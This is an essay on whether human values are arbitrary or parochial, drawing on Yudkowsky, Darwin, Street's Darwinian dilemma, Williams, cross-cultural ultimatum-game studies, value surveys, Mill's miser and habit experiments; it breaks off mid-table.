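Whether human values are arbitrary for some other reason depends on what kind of justification we expect. If a justification has to persuade every possible reasoner, no one's values can be justified, so human values are no more arbitrary than any others. If it only has to cite something worth caring about, people can often give one, as when someone stops a beating because it hurts the victim. Parfit would have gone further and said that a Pebblesorter in agony has a reason to want the agony to end, even if she minds only the time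 it takes from her sorting. On Yudkowsky's view, we can say that someone should spare her the agony, but not that she has overlooked anything.

The argument also assumes that all humans mean the same thing by "should", which several readers doubted. If two human cultures differed as deeply as we differ from the Pebblesorters, each would have its own "should". Only evidence about real cultures can show how deeply they differ.

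### Reared like hive-bees

The Pebblesorters are fictional, but real animals also live by rules that most people would find appalling. Worker bees kill their brothers, the drones, and queens kill their fertile daughters. In *The Descent of Man*, Charles Darwin imagined humans reared under exactly the same conditions as hive-bees. He wrote that unmarried women would "think it a sacred duty to kill their brothers", mothers would try to kill their fertile daughters, and nobody would think of interfering. "Reared" is a little misleading, because a human baby brought up among bees would still have human instincts. The example works only if the species had a different ancestry.

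Darwin thought it highly probable that any animal with strong social instincts would acquire a conscience once its intellect was nearly as developed as ours. A passing impulse such as hunger can overpower the social instinct, but once satisfied it fades and leaves only a faint memory, while the social instinct is always present. An animal that remembers giving in to the impulse will compare the two and feel dissatisfied. Language then allows the community to tell its members how to behave, and habit strengthens their obedience. An intelligent bee would go through the same process, and would presumably feel remorse for having spared a brother. Darwin did not conclude that conscience is an illusion, but his account implies that what intelligent social animals feel they ought to do depends on how their species lives.

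*The Times* condemned Darwin's theory for undermining the foundations of social order, according to the Darwin Correspondence Project. The religious writer Frances Power Cobbe thought that human virtue would not survive if the theory were generally accepted. Darwin replied that he hoped few people's belief in virtue rested on so weak a basis.

The philosopher Henry Sidgwick raised a more interesting objection. He felt sure that "a superior bee" would look for a milder way to control the population. Darwin answered that many human societies had controlled theirs by killing infant girls. This shows that intelligent beings can live with brutal customs, but Sidgwick could reply that people who reflect on such customs tend to give them up. A reflective bee might notice that her brothers suffer and ask why the custom should continue. But she would count their suffering against the custom only if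 she already cared about it, and life in a hive might never have led her to care.

### Boredom and the best of three

Selection favours genes that leave more copies of themselves, but hardly any animal wants to leave copies of its genes. An animal could not work out how each meal would affect its number of grandchildren quickly enough to survive. Animals that wanted sweet food, sex, or the safety of their young left more descendants, who inherited these wants without knowing how they had helped their ancestors reproduce. That is why people who use contraception still want sex. A miser may first want money for what it buys and later come to love it for its own sake, but animals wanted sex for its own sake from the start, even though it contributed to reproduction.

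Yudkowsky gives a less obvious example in *Value is Fragile* (2009). People dislike doing the same thing over and over, but an intelligent agent need not share this dislike. It would have an instrumental reason to try new things, since it might otherwise miss better options, but an efficient agent stops when there is nothing left worth finding out.

Suppose an agent has thirty days and can do one of three activities each day. The activities have fixed values of 4, 7 and 10, but the agent does not know at first which is which. An efficient optimiser tries each of them once, which is worth 21, and then repeats the best one for the remaining 27 days, for a total of 291. Now take a person who likes variety. For her, an activity has its full value only if she did it on neither of the previous two days, and otherwise it has half. Once both have tried all three, they value the next three days as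 follows:

| Plan | Value to the optimiser | Value to the person |
|---|---|---|
| Repeat the best activity | 30 | 15 |
| Rotate through all three | 21 | 21 |

The optimiser repeats one activity, while the person rotates among the three. To test whether either wants novelty for its own sake, we can tell them on the first morning how much each activity is worth, so that neither needs to explore. This is the same test as imagining that penicillin does not work. The optimiser now has nothing to learn from new activities, so it does the best one every day, for a total of 300. The person still rotates, because rotating is worth 210 to her over the thirty days, while repeating the best activity is worth 155 (10 on the first day and 5 on each of the other 29).

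If the activities' values could change, the optimiser would return to the others only as often as the information was worth the time. Our ancestors presumably lived in a world like that, where a good patch of berries ran out and a poor one recovered. Selection seems to have given them a standing dislike of repetition rather than a way to calculate when to try something else.

The halved values in the example could mean that the person enjoys an activity less when she repeats it, in which case she may want variety only as a means to enjoyment. Or they could mean that she minds the repetition itself. Yudkowsky tries to isolate the second possibility by describing a mind that replays one perfect experience forever. We can add that the experience never fades. If people still find this future bleak, and are not just imagining how bored they would be, then they value novelty as an end.

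Valuing variety as an end is parochial, because an optimiser that repeats the best activity makes no mistake. Yudkowsky claims that the vast majority of possible optimisers would behave this way. That is plausible for agents whose goals do not include variety, since repeating the best activity is efficient, but nobody knows how to count possible goals.

### Street's dilemma

A debunking argument tries to cast doubt on a value by explaining where it came from. Street's "Darwinian dilemma" is the best-known one about evolution. She uses it against realists, who think that some things are valuable regardless of anyone's attitudes. She does not argue that nothing is valuable.

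Street begins with the premise that natural selection has greatly influenced what people value. In most times and places, people have thought that their children's interests matter more than those of strangers, that favours should be returned, and that deliberate harm deserves punishment. They might have thought that kindness is a reason to punish someone, but creatures with such attitudes would have left few descendants. Street thinks selection worked indirectly, by shaping simple tendencies such as a chimpanzee's inclination to help another that has groomed it. These tendencies then shaped the judgements that humans make with language and reflection. If we had evolved more like lions, males might often feel obliged to kill another male's young, and females might not hold it against them. She admits that the details are speculative but thinks the outline is secure.

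The realist then has to say how these evolutionary pressures relate to the independent truths about value.

1. Suppose there is no relation. Selection then pushed our values in directions that had nothing to do with the truth, as wind and tides push a boat whose owner wants to reach Bermuda. The boat might arrive, but only by luck. Reflection cannot correct the course, because we can test a value judgement only against other value judgements, and selection influenced those too. Most of our value judgements are therefore probably false, which few realists will accept.

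2. Suppose there is a relation. The realist must then say that our ancestors survived partly because they could detect truths about value. Street treats this "tracking account" as a scientific hypothesis and compares it with a simpler one, the "adaptive link account". People who judged that they should care for their children did care for them, and so left more children, whether or not the judgement was true.

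Street gives three reasons for preferring the adaptive link account. It assumes less, because it does not need independent truths about value. It is clearer, because a creature that fails to notice a predator may be eaten, but realists have not explained how failing to notice an independent truth about value would harm a creature. It also explains more, including attitudes that many people reject on reflection, such as the tendency to treat outsiders worse than members of one's own group. The tracking account could explain that tendency by saying that outsiders really do matter less, but realists would then have to accept that claim.

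Since both options fail, Street concludes that truths about value depend on the attitudes of those who value things. If so, we don't need to explain a lucky match between our attitudes and an independent standard. Yudkowsky's view avoids the dilemma similarly, by tying the meaning of "right" to concerns that humans actually have.

Realists often cite pain as something that is bad whatever anyone's attitudes are. Street asks whether a sensation has to be unwelcome to count as pain. If it doesn't have to be, a drug might make a patient enjoy the same sensation, and it is hard to see why he would have a reason to stop it. If it does have to be, pain depends on an attitude, the sufferer's own dislike. A realist can accept the second option and say that pain is bad because the sufferer dislikes it, and that this is true whatever anyone believes about value. This realism is narrower than the one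 Street attacks, but it is enough for much of what Parfit wanted to say about agony.

### Whether evolution could have got values right

Other realists defend their position against the dilemma. Artiga (2015), in *Rescuing Tracking Theories of Morality*, argues that the three main objections to a tracking relation are flawed. A seminar handout, *Epistemic Companions-in-Guilt and Street's Darwinian Dilemma* (2011), sets out the common reply that Street's argument proves too much, because if it refutes realism about reasons for action, it also refutes realism about reasons for belief. It is much harder to accept that our reasons for belief depend on our attitudes than that our reasons for action do. Street can point out that true beliefs about cliffs and predators helped our ancestors survive, but it is less obvious that our ancestors also needed independent truths about what counts as a reason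 to believe something.

David Enoch gives the reply that is hardest to dismiss. In *The epistemological challenge to metanormative realism* (2010), he takes the challenge to be explaining why our beliefs about value correlate with independent truths. Two things can correlate without either affecting the other, as two clocks agree if the same person set them both. Enoch suggests that survival is at least somewhat good. Selection favoured beliefs that promote survival, such as the belief that one should look after one's children. These beliefs therefore tend to recommend things that really are good, although our ancestors never detected any truth about value. Enoch calls this a pre-established harmony, after Leibniz's theory that God had set mind and body in step.

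The obvious objection is that Enoch assumes survival is good, which is one of the beliefs the dilemma calls into question. A Pebblesorter could argue the same way, starting from the claim that prime heaps are good, adding that sexual selection favoured ancestors who admired them, and concluding that her species' beliefs about heaps tend to be true. Enoch can fairly answer that nobody can defend a way of forming beliefs without relying on some beliefs, just as scientists who study eyesight have to use their eyes. A realist therefore need not give up her values when she learns how they evolved, but this answer gives her no independent way to show that humans, rather than the Pebblesorters, were lucky enough to evolve true beliefs about value.

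Skarsaune (2011), in *Darwin and moral realism*, considers two cases for a basic claim such as that pleasure is usually good. If the claim is true, selection led us towards the truth in roughly the way Enoch describes. If it is false, our values are badly mistaken, and a realist should say so. Skarsaune concludes that the dilemma adds nothing to the realist's existing worries about knowledge. However, we do not know in advance which case we are in. Someone who believed that pleasure is good partly because nearly everyone agrees should become less confident on learning that selection would have produced the agreement whether or not pleasure is good.

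### What is wrong with being parochial

Some human values may be less parochial than they look. Yudkowsky expects laughter to be far rarer than mercy among evolved species. He thinks compassion could be common among them because it grew out of cooperation, which is useful in many environments. Suppose that each of two neighbours can do the other a daily favour, in which the giver loses 1 and the receiver gains 3. If both do so, each gains 2 a day. A neighbour who accepts the first favour without returning it gains 3, but gets nothing more once the other stops helping. Had she cooperated, she would have had 4 by the end of the second day. This is true whatever she wants to do with her gains, including sorting pebbles. Selection could then have turned a useful habit of helping into concern for the neighbour, much as it turned useful exploration into a dislike of repetition.

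This argument defends only some human values, and only part of what people mean by compassion. The neighbours have a reason to help those who can help them back, but not to help the weak or to keep helping once they stop benefiting. An efficient agent could cooperate without feeling any concern. Hive-bees cooperate extremely well but kill their brothers. Finding a value everywhere would not justify it either. If most species in the galaxy enjoyed revenge, that would not give us a reason to take it up.

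A different answer is that the critic is also judging possible futures by human values, which many possible minds would not share. In *Value is Fragile*, Yudkowsky imagines a critic who does not want to bind the future to provincial human values and would be content to let alien minds pursue their own goals. Yudkowsky would welcome strange aliens too, but he suspects that the critic is picturing aliens who are conscious, enjoy their lives, make discoveries and do not repeat one experience forever. A machine that felt nothing and turned everything it could reach into paperclips would also be pursuing its own goal, and the critic would probably be horrified by it.

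Nate Soares, who like Yudkowsky works on the risks of artificial intelligence, makes the same point with another parable. Human explorers meet the drones of an ant queen. She would like to kill the humans for their resources, and offers to trade only because they are too powerful. When the humans ask whether sentient beings naturally respect one another, the drones answer that this is peculiar to humans. Soares distinguishes liking vanilla ice cream from wanting everyone, including aliens, to have what they enjoy. The second is much more generous, but the ant queen need not share either.

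This answer separates who holds a value from whom it benefits. If only one species wanted every sentient being to flourish, its value would be parochial but not narrow-minded. But Yudkowsky also claims that a future that does not inherit human values in detail would contain almost nothing of worth. To support this, he also has to show that minds with other origins would rarely have conscious, varied and enjoyable lives. That is harder to argue for evolved species the more common compassion is among them, although it could still be true of artificial minds.

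Bernard Williams, in *The Human Prejudice* (2006), denied that loyalty to the human point of view is a prejudice. Critics who call it "speciesism" are comparing it to racism. Williams agreed that human beings have no special importance to the universe, but he argued that nothing does, because the universe has no point of view from which human concerns could look petty. People can care more about human beings without claiming that humans matter more from every point of view. Williams also thought that "he is a human being" works differently as a reason from "he is white". Racists, he argued, usually support their preference with false claims about other people's intelligence or character, whereas we openly treat someone's being human as a reason to rescue him.

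Williams then imagined benevolent, fair-minded and far-sighted aliens who come to Earth and judge it necessary to remove us. Some people might be convinced by the aliens' reasoning and help them, and Williams thought the right question to ask these people is which side they are on. Peter Singer, the best-known critic of speciesism, replied that people have asked the same question in wars and ethnic conflicts to make any doubt look like treason. This reply raises a serious difficulty for Williams, who has to explain why loyalty to a species is acceptable when loyalty to a race is not. It is not enough that people express loyalty to their species openly, since many racists have been open too. But Singer's argument also depends on values that some species might not share, because it appeals to the suffering of animals, which human beings can come to care about and the ant queen might not.

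Williams and Yudkowsky both side with humans against the Pebblesorters, but for different reasons. Yudkowsky does so because he thinks humans care about the right things, not because they are human. Williams thinks that being human can itself be a reason for us to side with humans. If the visiting aliens cared about sentient lives more consistently than people do, Yudkowsky's reason could favour the aliens, while Williams's would still favour humans.

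## Fair offers in fifteen small societies

Yudkowsky's defence of human values assumes that people largely share them. If they don't, values may be parochial to each culture. Anthropologists have described many different customs, but customs can differ because people want different things for their own sake or because they have different ideas about how to get the same things. Economists have tried to separate these explanations with simple games played for money.

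In the ultimatum game, an experimenter gives one player, the proposer, a sum of money to divide with a second player, the responder. The proposer offers a share. If the responder accepts, each keeps their part, and if the responder refuses, neither gets anything. They play once, without learning who the other is. A responder who wants only money will accept any offer above zero, and a proposer who wants only money and knows this will offer as little as possible. But university students most often offer half, and they refuse offers of 20 per cent about half the time.

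Students in different countries play so similarly that the pattern looked like human nature. Then in 1996 the anthropologist Joseph Henrich tried the game with the Machiguenga, who grow crops in forest clearings in the Peruvian Amazon. They offered 26 per cent on average and refused almost nothing. To find out whether this was a fluke, Henrich, Boyd and colleagues (2005), in *“Economic man” in cross-cultural perspective*, compared fifteen small societies of foragers, herders, forest gardeners and farmers. In all, 564 pairs played, for stakes worth at least a day's local wages. The results for nine of the societies show how much they differed:

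| Society | Mean offer | Offers refused | Offers of 20% or less refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lamalera (Indonesia) | 57% | not comparable | not comparable |
| Aché (Paraguay) | 48% | 0 of 51 | 0 of 2 |
| Orma (Kenya) | 44% | 2 of 56 | none made |
| Au (Papua New Guinea) | 43% | 8 of 30 | 1 of 1 |
| Gnau (Papua New Guinea) | 38% | 10 of 25 | 3 of 6 |
| Tsimane (Bolivia) | 37% | 0 of 70 | 0 of 5 |
| Hadza (Tanzania) | 33% | 13 of 55 | 9 of 21 |
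| Machiguenga (Peru) | 26% | 1 of 21 | 1 of 10 |
| Quichua (Ecuador) | 25% | 0 of 14 | 0 of 3 |

The whale hunters of Lamalera divided packs of cigarettes worth ten days' wages instead of money, which would have looked like gambling. Most offered half, and most of the rest offered more. The researcher showed responders made-up offers instead of real ones, so their refusals cannot be compared with those in the other societies.

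In none of the fifteen societies did proposers commonly offer the minimum. Responders in about half of them behaved roughly as if they wanted only money, but this is weak evidence about the Aché, who rarely received a low offer. The most surprising results came from the Au and Gnau, who refused offers of more than half nearly as often as offers of less than half. In their villages, accepting a gift creates a strong obligation to repay it, perhaps at a time or in a form that suits the giver. The debtor has lower standing until then, so people often turn down very large gifts.

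Henrich and colleagues also ranked the societies by how far people's livelihoods depended on cooperating with others outside the close family, and by an index of market integration that combined trade, settlement size and political complexity. To rank them, the field researchers stood in a line and swapped places until everyone agreed on the order. These two rough measures together accounted for 47 per cent of the variation in average offers between societies. Offers were higher where people traded and cooperated more, but the correlation does not show which caused which. A person's age, sex, wealth and schooling did not consistently predict what they offered.

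### Two proposers who want only money

Two proposers can make very different offers while wanting the same thing, so higher offers in Lamalera don't by themselves show that people there care more about fairness than the Machiguenga do. Suppose each proposer has 10 units to divide and wants only to keep as many as possible. Suppose also that responders in both societies always accept an offer of 5 but differ in how often they accept an offer of 2.

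| Chance that an offer of 2 succeeds | Expected gain from offering 2 | Expected gain from offering 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.9 × 8 = 7.2 | 5 |
| 0.4 | 0.4 × 8 = 3.2 | 5 |

The first proposer offers 2 and the second offers 5. They have the same utility function, though someone watching might call the first greedy and the second fair. For both, offering 2 is better whenever its chance of being accepted is above 5/8.

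Henrich and colleagues tried to rule this explanation out by estimating which offer would have earned a proposer the most in each society where responders had refused enough offers. The average offer was higher than this estimate in every such society, though for the Hadza the gap could have been chance. Ordinary dislike of risk could not explain the larger gaps. It came closest for the Shona of Zimbabwe, but even they would have had to like four cents for certain as much as an even chance of nine dollars. However, the proposers did not know the true odds of refusal. In several societies the average offer was just above the highest offer that responders might plausibly have refused, so a proposer who wanted only money might have offered about as much for fear that a lower offer would be refused.

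In one Ecuadorian community, the Achuar and the Quichua live together and often intermarry. The researcher paired players at random, so proposers from both groups faced the same mix of responders. The Achuar still offered 43 per cent on average and the Quichua 25 per cent. Both groups therefore faced the same real chance of refusal for any given offer, though they may have had different beliefs about that chance.

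Refusals are better evidence than offers of what people want, because a responder has nothing to predict. A Hadza man who turns down 20 per cent of three days' wages knows he is giving up money, so he must want something else more. He may want to punish a mean offer, or to avoid feeling humiliated. The Au who refuse generous offers also give up money, but perhaps only to stay out of debt, which would make their refusal instrumental. Nobody could have collected such a debt from an anonymous stranger after a single game, so those who refused were following a habit, doubting the anonymity, or objecting to large gifts as such.

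### When the other player cannot refuse

The dictator game removes the responder's power to refuse. The first player divides the money, the second gets whatever the first gives, and the game ends. A first player who gives x of 10 units keeps 10 − x for certain, so if he wants only money he gives nothing, whatever he believes about other people. Fear of refusal therefore cannot explain any difference between societies in how much people give in this game.

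Henrich and colleagues ran this game in three of their fifteen societies. The Orma gave 31 per cent on average, the Hadza 20 per cent and the Tsimane 32 per cent. These averages are 60 to 86 per cent of what the same groups offered in the ultimatum game, so fear of refusal can explain at most the remaining 14 to 40 per cent of those offers. Few or none of the players gave nothing, although that is the most common choice among students.

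A second round of research used the dictator game much more widely. *Markets, Religion, Community Size, and the Evolution of Fairness and Punishment* (Henrich, Ensminger and colleagues, 2010) reports results from fifteen populations, five of which the first project had also sampled. They ranged from Hadza foragers to wage workers in Accra, Ghana. The stake was now one day's local wage everywhere, and average gifts ranged from 26 to 47 per cent of it. This time the researchers measured market integration by the share of a household's calories that it bought rather than grew, hunted or fished. Living in a community that bought all its food and followed Christianity or Islam, rather than one that bought none and followed a local religion, was associated with giving about 23 percentage points more of the stake. The Au were again an exception, giving a lot although they bought only about 1 per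 cent of their food.

In the dictator game, people in many societies give money to a stranger who cannot retaliate, and some give much more than others. Their beliefs may still affect how much they give. Henrich and colleagues acknowledge that players may doubt that they are anonymous or worry about what the experimenter thinks of them. Someone who gives half to look decent to a visiting anthropologist may not care how the money is divided.

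Players may also have different ideas about what the game is. In a public goods game, each player can contribute to a fund, which the experimenter increases and then shares out equally. The Orma recognised this as a *harambee*, a collection their communities hold to build a road or a school, and called it "the harambee game." Richer households are expected to give more to a real *harambee*, and richer players gave more in the experiment. The ultimatum game didn't remind the Orma of any such custom, and wealth made no difference to their offers in it. They seem to have matched the game to a familiar situation and followed the rule for that situation, rather than applying the same level of generosity to every game.

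Henrich and colleagues think people can come to follow such rules for their own sake. Children imitate generous or selfish adults without any reward, and still do so months later. Since societies have different rules and a child has to fit into the one it is born into, humans may have evolved to absorb local norms as "valued goals in themselves." If so, culture sets some terminal values, and a person brought up in Lamalera would want an equal division even where nobody would think less of him for keeping more.

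But some of their own evidence suggests that people adjust to their surroundings instead. Hadza in the largest camp offered 40 per cent on average and those in the smaller camps 27 per cent, although camps soon break up and people often move between them. A woman who changes camp probably keeps the same terminal values and expects different treatment in a large camp. To tell whether a generous proposer values equal shares for their own sake, we could move him to a place where people find an equal offer ridiculous. He would soon offer less if he wanted only to be respected, but if he wanted equality he would put up with the ridicule, or at least regret giving in to it.

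### The same act under different beliefs

The psychologist Karl Duncker described the general problem in a 1939 attack on ethical relativism. He argued that people judge an act as they understand it in its circumstances, rather than the bare physical act, and he called this understanding the act's "situational meaning". *Diversity and invariance in human social action* (Zinken and Costall, 2019) relates this notion to the debate about whether language shapes thought. Medieval Christians, for example, condemned lending at interest, while their descendants accept it. Duncker's explanation was that medieval borrowers were often poor people who needed money to live, so the lender profited from their distress, whereas someone who borrows to build a factory expects a profit and gives the lender a share. A medieval critic and a modern banker could both think it wrong to exploit the needy and disagree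 about interest only because they have different loans in mind.

Solomon Asch, who developed Duncker's argument, used the more dramatic example of societies in which people kill their ageing parents. If they believe that everyone lives on after death in the physical condition they died in, a loving son might kill his father while the father is still strong. We would be horrified, but we might do the same if we shared that belief.

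Duncker's argument shows that people with different customs do not necessarily have different terminal values, but it does not show that people everywhere have the same ones. The philosopher Richard Brandt looked for a counterexample while studying the ethics of the Hopi of Arizona, which he described in 1954. Hopi children tied birds to strings and played with them so roughly that the birds usually died, and adults did not object. Brandt asked whether some Hopi belief would explain this, such as that birds feel no pain or are rewarded after death, but he found none. He cautiously concluded that the Hopi probably just cared less about animal suffering than he did.

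A follower of Duncker could say that Brandt missed the relevant belief, or that a bird "means" something different to a Hopi child. The first reply is reasonable, since a visitor can easily miss a belief, but its defender must eventually say what the belief is. The second explains little unless the meaning consists of factual beliefs. The son who believes "He will live forever in the body he dies in" holds a factual belief, and he may share our values. But "A bird's pain is nothing to worry about" is a value, and counting it as part of what the act means hides the disagreement instead of explaining it.

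### Tastes that are the same everywhere

Stigler and Becker's claim that everyone has the same tastes goes further than Duncker's argument. On their theory, people want market goods only as inputs, which they combine with time and experience to produce the things they really want. A man who has listened to a lot of music gets more out of each further hour than a beginner does, so he listens more. Stigler and Becker would say that he and the beginner want musical enjoyment equally, and that he has become better at producing it.

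The same approach could explain the different offers in the ultimatum game. Perhaps everyone wants a good standing among their neighbours. People in Lamalera get it by dividing things equally, as they divide a whale among everyone with a claim to it, while the Au get it by giving more than others can repay. Offers would then differ because people know what wins respect where they live, much as people in different climates wear different clothes to stay comfortable.

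It is a plausible story, but anyone can construct one like it for any two people. Suppose that Ana has the utility function u₁ and Ben has u₂, and that they disagree about everything. We can define a single function U by

U(x, 1) = u₁(x) and U(x, 2) = u₂(x)

where x is an outcome and the second number stands for a person's background. Now Ana and Ben both have the utility function U, and differ only in that her background is 1 and his is 2. This would work equally well for a human and a Pebblesorter. It leaves every choice that either would make unchanged, so no choice could ever count against it.

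The claim that tastes are universal can be tested only if its defenders specify the background and measure it separately from the choices it is supposed to explain. Henrich and colleagues provide a partial test. If trading with strangers teaches people that fair offers pay, then those who trade or work for wages should make higher offers than others in the same society. The Orma who did wage work offered more, but in six other societies wage work made no difference. This counts against the simplest version of the explanation, but everyone in a community may learn from the experience of those who trade, or communities may pass on different terminal values. A critic of Stigler and Becker faces a similar requirement, since he can explain any difference in behaviour just as easily by saying that people want different things.

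### Guns and circumcision

Yudkowsky thinks that some moral disputes are about ends rather than means. In *Terminal Values and Instrumental Values*, he suggests that both sides of the argument over banning guns may want less crime, but doubts that the argument over female circumcision is really a factual one about how best to treat women fairly or make them happy.

It involves more factual disagreement than he suggests. The political scientist Gerry Mackie argued in 1996 that many families have their daughters cut because men in their community will not marry an uncut woman. A family that gave up the practice alone would harm its daughter's prospects, even if every other family privately wished to stop too. Mackie compared this with foot-binding in China, which declined quickly once groups of families pledged together not to bind their daughters' feet or let their sons marry women with bound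 feet. Parents who would stop as soon as others did wanted the cutting only so that their daughters could marry well, which many of the practice's opponents also want for their own daughters.

Other defenders give reasons that a pledge would not affect. One man may believe that God commands the practice, and he might give it up if a religious scholar convinced him otherwise. Another may think that women should feel less sexual desire, and still think so after learning everything about the medical risks and the marriage market. Yudkowsky's description fits the second man. People on the same side of a dispute may hold their position for different reasons, so it would be a mistake to sort whole disputes into those about facts and those about ends. The gun dispute can also be about ends if some people value freedom for its own sake and others do not.

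### What value surveys measure

Surveys reach far more people than experiments or fieldwork. The psychologist Shalom Schwartz asked people in many countries to rate how important various values were as guiding principles in their lives. From their answers he identified ten broad values and arranged them in a circle: self-direction, stimulation, hedonism, achievement, power, security, conformity, tradition, benevolence and universalism (concern for all people and for nature). People who rate one value highly tend to rate its neighbours highly too, and the values across the circle lower. Someone who prizes self-direction, for example, usually cares less about conformity. Schwartz found roughly the same circle in very different cultures. Average priorities were also fairly similar, with benevolence near the top in most countries and power near the bottom.

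If these ten values are terminal, human beings have much the same list of ends. They could still disagree about ends, because a utility function also specifies how much each end is worth. Two sisters may both value independence and family loyalty, yet one may leave home for a career while the other stays to look after their parents. They can agree about what each choice would lead to and still disagree about which is better.

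In 2024, Joshua Conrad Jackson and Danila Medvedev examined whether countries are coming to agree, using the World Values Survey, which has questioned representative samples of the public since 1981. Their data covered 406,185 people in 76 countries and the 40 questions that every round of the survey had included. For each question, they measured how widely the countries' average answers were spread. The spread grew for 27 of the 40, including by 141 per cent for whether homosexuality is justifiable and by 42 per cent for whether obedience is an important quality in a child. Between the earliest and latest surveys, the share of people who chose obedience fell from 39 to 18 per cent in Australia and rose from 32 to 49 per cent in Pakistan.

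Most of this divergence was between rich Western countries and the rest of the world, and it slowed in the later surveys. Neighbouring countries became more alike. Wealth alone cannot explain the pattern. Average incomes in both Canada and Hong Kong rose from about $25,000 to about $50,000 between 2000 and 2020. On a scale from 0 to 1, acceptance of homosexuality rose from 0.49 to 0.74 in Canada but only from 0.29 to 0.44 in Hong Kong.

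*Everyday norms have become more permissive over time and vary across cultures* (2025) surveyed 25,422 people in 90 societies about 150 unwritten rules for behaviour in ordinary situations. These rules still differ between societies, but they have generally become more permissive. Two countries can move apart even while both become more permissive, if one changes faster, as Canada and Hong Kong did.

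None of this shows that terminal values are diverging. A parent may want an obedient child because defiance is dangerous where they live, or because employers there punish it. If Australian parents have stopped worrying about these risks and Pakistani parents have not, their answers will diverge even if they all only want their children to do well. Views on divorce also seem to depend on other values. *Cultural and personal values interact to predict divorce* (2025) found that people who value self-direction and pleasure are more likely to think divorce justifiable, and those who value tradition and conformity less likely. Some people may approve of divorce only because it lets people direct their own lives.

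The psychologist Milton Rokeach tried to separate ends from means in a survey published in 1973, which asks people to rank 18 "terminal" values by importance and, separately, 18 "instrumental" ones. His terminal values are desirable states of life, such as freedom, salvation and a comfortable life, and his instrumental values are ways of behaving, such as being honest, ambitious or obedient. This report uses the words differently. If a person wants a comfortable life only so that she can write novels, but wants to be honest even when it does her no good, then comfort is instrumental for her and honesty is terminal.

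Schwartz's early questionnaires followed Rokeach in presenting some values as states and others as ways of behaving. Schwartz found that this distinction had little effect on how people's ratings grouped together, and he later dropped it. Other critics doubted that people ranking the same word meant the same thing by it, since "freedom" might mean free elections to one person and being left alone to another.

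These surveys therefore measure what people consider important, but not whether they want it for its own sake. In a better survey, researchers would ask a parent who chose obedience whether she would still want it if her child would be just as safe and successful without it.

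## The miser and how a means becomes an end

A parent who first demands obedience to keep her child safe may, twenty years later, want obedience whether or not it keeps anyone safe. The miser is the usual example of such a change. In *Utilitarianism* (1863), John Stuart Mill wrote that money is originally no more desirable than "any heap of glittering pebbles", because it is worth only what it will buy. Yet many people come to want it for itself. Mill observed that "the desire to possess it is often stronger than the desire to use it", and that this desire may keep growing while the person loses interest in everything money could buy. He thought the miser came to want money itself by associating it with the many things he wanted that it had helped him get.

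A rich man who goes on saving is not necessarily a miser in this sense. He may be afraid of ruin or like to keep his options open, and in either case he still values money as a means. To find out, we could offer to trade his hoard for a guaranteed income that would pay for anything he will ever want to buy. If he trusts the guarantee and still refuses, he probably wants the money itself.

Mill's example is a problem for his own theory that people desire only happiness for its own sake. He answered that money, once loved for itself, has become part of the miser's happiness. G. E. Moore, in the chapter *Hedonism* of his *Principia Ethica* (1903), called Mill's admissions about money and virtue a "naked and glaring contradiction" of the claim that people desire only pleasure. If the miser wants money for the pleasure of owning it, money is still a means to pleasure, but if he wants the money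 itself, he has an end other than pleasure. Mill held that desiring a thing for itself and finding the thought of it pleasant are the same fact. But the thought of money may please the miser because he wants money, in which case the pleasure is not his end.

Mill thought that people come to love virtue in the same way. They first behave well to gain pleasure or avoid pain, and later want to be good even when they gain nothing by it. He thought life would be poor if people could not acquire new ends like this, and he objected to the love of money only where it harms others. Since the miser and the virtuous person acquired their ends in the same way, the fact that an end began as a means does not count against it. Someone who thinks the miser's end is arbitrary has to find fault with what he wants, perhaps because money that is never spent does nobody any good.

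The psychologist Gordon Allport made Mill's observation into a general theory of personality. In *The Functional Autonomy of Motives*, Allport (1937) argued that adult motives grow out of earlier ones but no longer depend on them, as a tree no longer depends on its seed. He was replying to the many psychologists of his day who traced every adult motive to a few instincts that all people share. In one example, a man who first went to sea to earn a living has become a wealthy banker and still longs for the sea. In another, a good craftsman cannot bring himself to do a slipshod job, even when careful work loses him money.

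Allport's best example is a mother who did not want her child. At first she looks after him only because she fears the neighbours and the law, or hopes he will support her when she is old. Years later he is a criminal who drains her savings, and the neighbours blame her for indulging him, but she will not give him up. None of her original reasons still holds, and some now count against him, so her devotion can hardly rest on them. It is less certain that those reasons turned into the devotion. Natural selection has disposed most parents to love their children, and the years of care may only have given that disposition time to take effect.

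### Pressing a lever for food that has become disgusting

Allport's stories have other possible explanations. The banker may want to go back to sea because he would enjoy it, which would make the sea a means to pleasure. A stricter test is outcome devaluation. An animal learns to press a lever for food. The experimenter then makes the food unattractive, for example by making the animal ill after it eats some, and gives the animal access to the lever again. If the animal was pressing to get the food, it should now press less. If it presses as much as before, its pressing no longer depends on the value of the food.

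A drop in pressing could have other causes. Illness might put a rat off everything, or the rat might learn to stop only after pressing and tasting the spoiled food. Adams and Dickinson (1981) controlled for both in *Instrumental Responding following Reinforcer Devaluation*. Their hungry rats earned one food by pressing a lever and received another food whatever they did. The experimenters then gave one group an aversion to the earned food and a control group an aversion to the free food. During the test, the lever produced nothing, so the rats could rely only on what they had already learnt. In both experiments, the rats with an aversion to the earned food pressed less than the control group. A further test confirmed that the two aversions were about equally strong. These rats had been pressing for the sake of the food, just as the agent in Yudkowsky's model gives penicillin for the sake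 of his sister's life.

In later experiments, Dickinson and his colleagues found that rats given much more training kept pressing for food they no longer wanted. Dickinson argued that a rat can notice that more pressing brings more food when it varies its pace. With long practice it stops experiencing this connection, so nothing keeps the action tied to the result. He argued that the amount of training is not itself the cause, since even a short period of training favours the same persistence if the amount of food depends only weakly on the amount of pressing.

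### Five attempts to give people a habit

Experimenters have had great difficulty showing that practice makes people act automatically too, though this seems obvious. In 2009, Tricomi and colleagues reported that people who had practised pressing keys for snacks on three days, instead of one, kept pressing after they had eaten their fill. *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits* (de Wit, Kindt and colleagues, 2018) describes five experiments of this kind with 304 people in all, two of which repeated Tricomi's as closely as possible.

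| What lost its value | People | Least practice | Most practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avoiding a shock to one wrist | 74 | 2 trials per signal | 33 trials per signal |
| Avoiding a loud noise in one ear | 72 | 4 trials per signal | 96 trials per signal |
| Coins in a computer game | 43 | 32 trials per signal | 160 trials per signal |
| M&Ms or Fritos (New York) | 64 | about 1,900 presses | about 8,600 presses |
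| M&Ms or popcorn (Amsterdam) | 51 | about 2,100 presses | about 11,400 presses |

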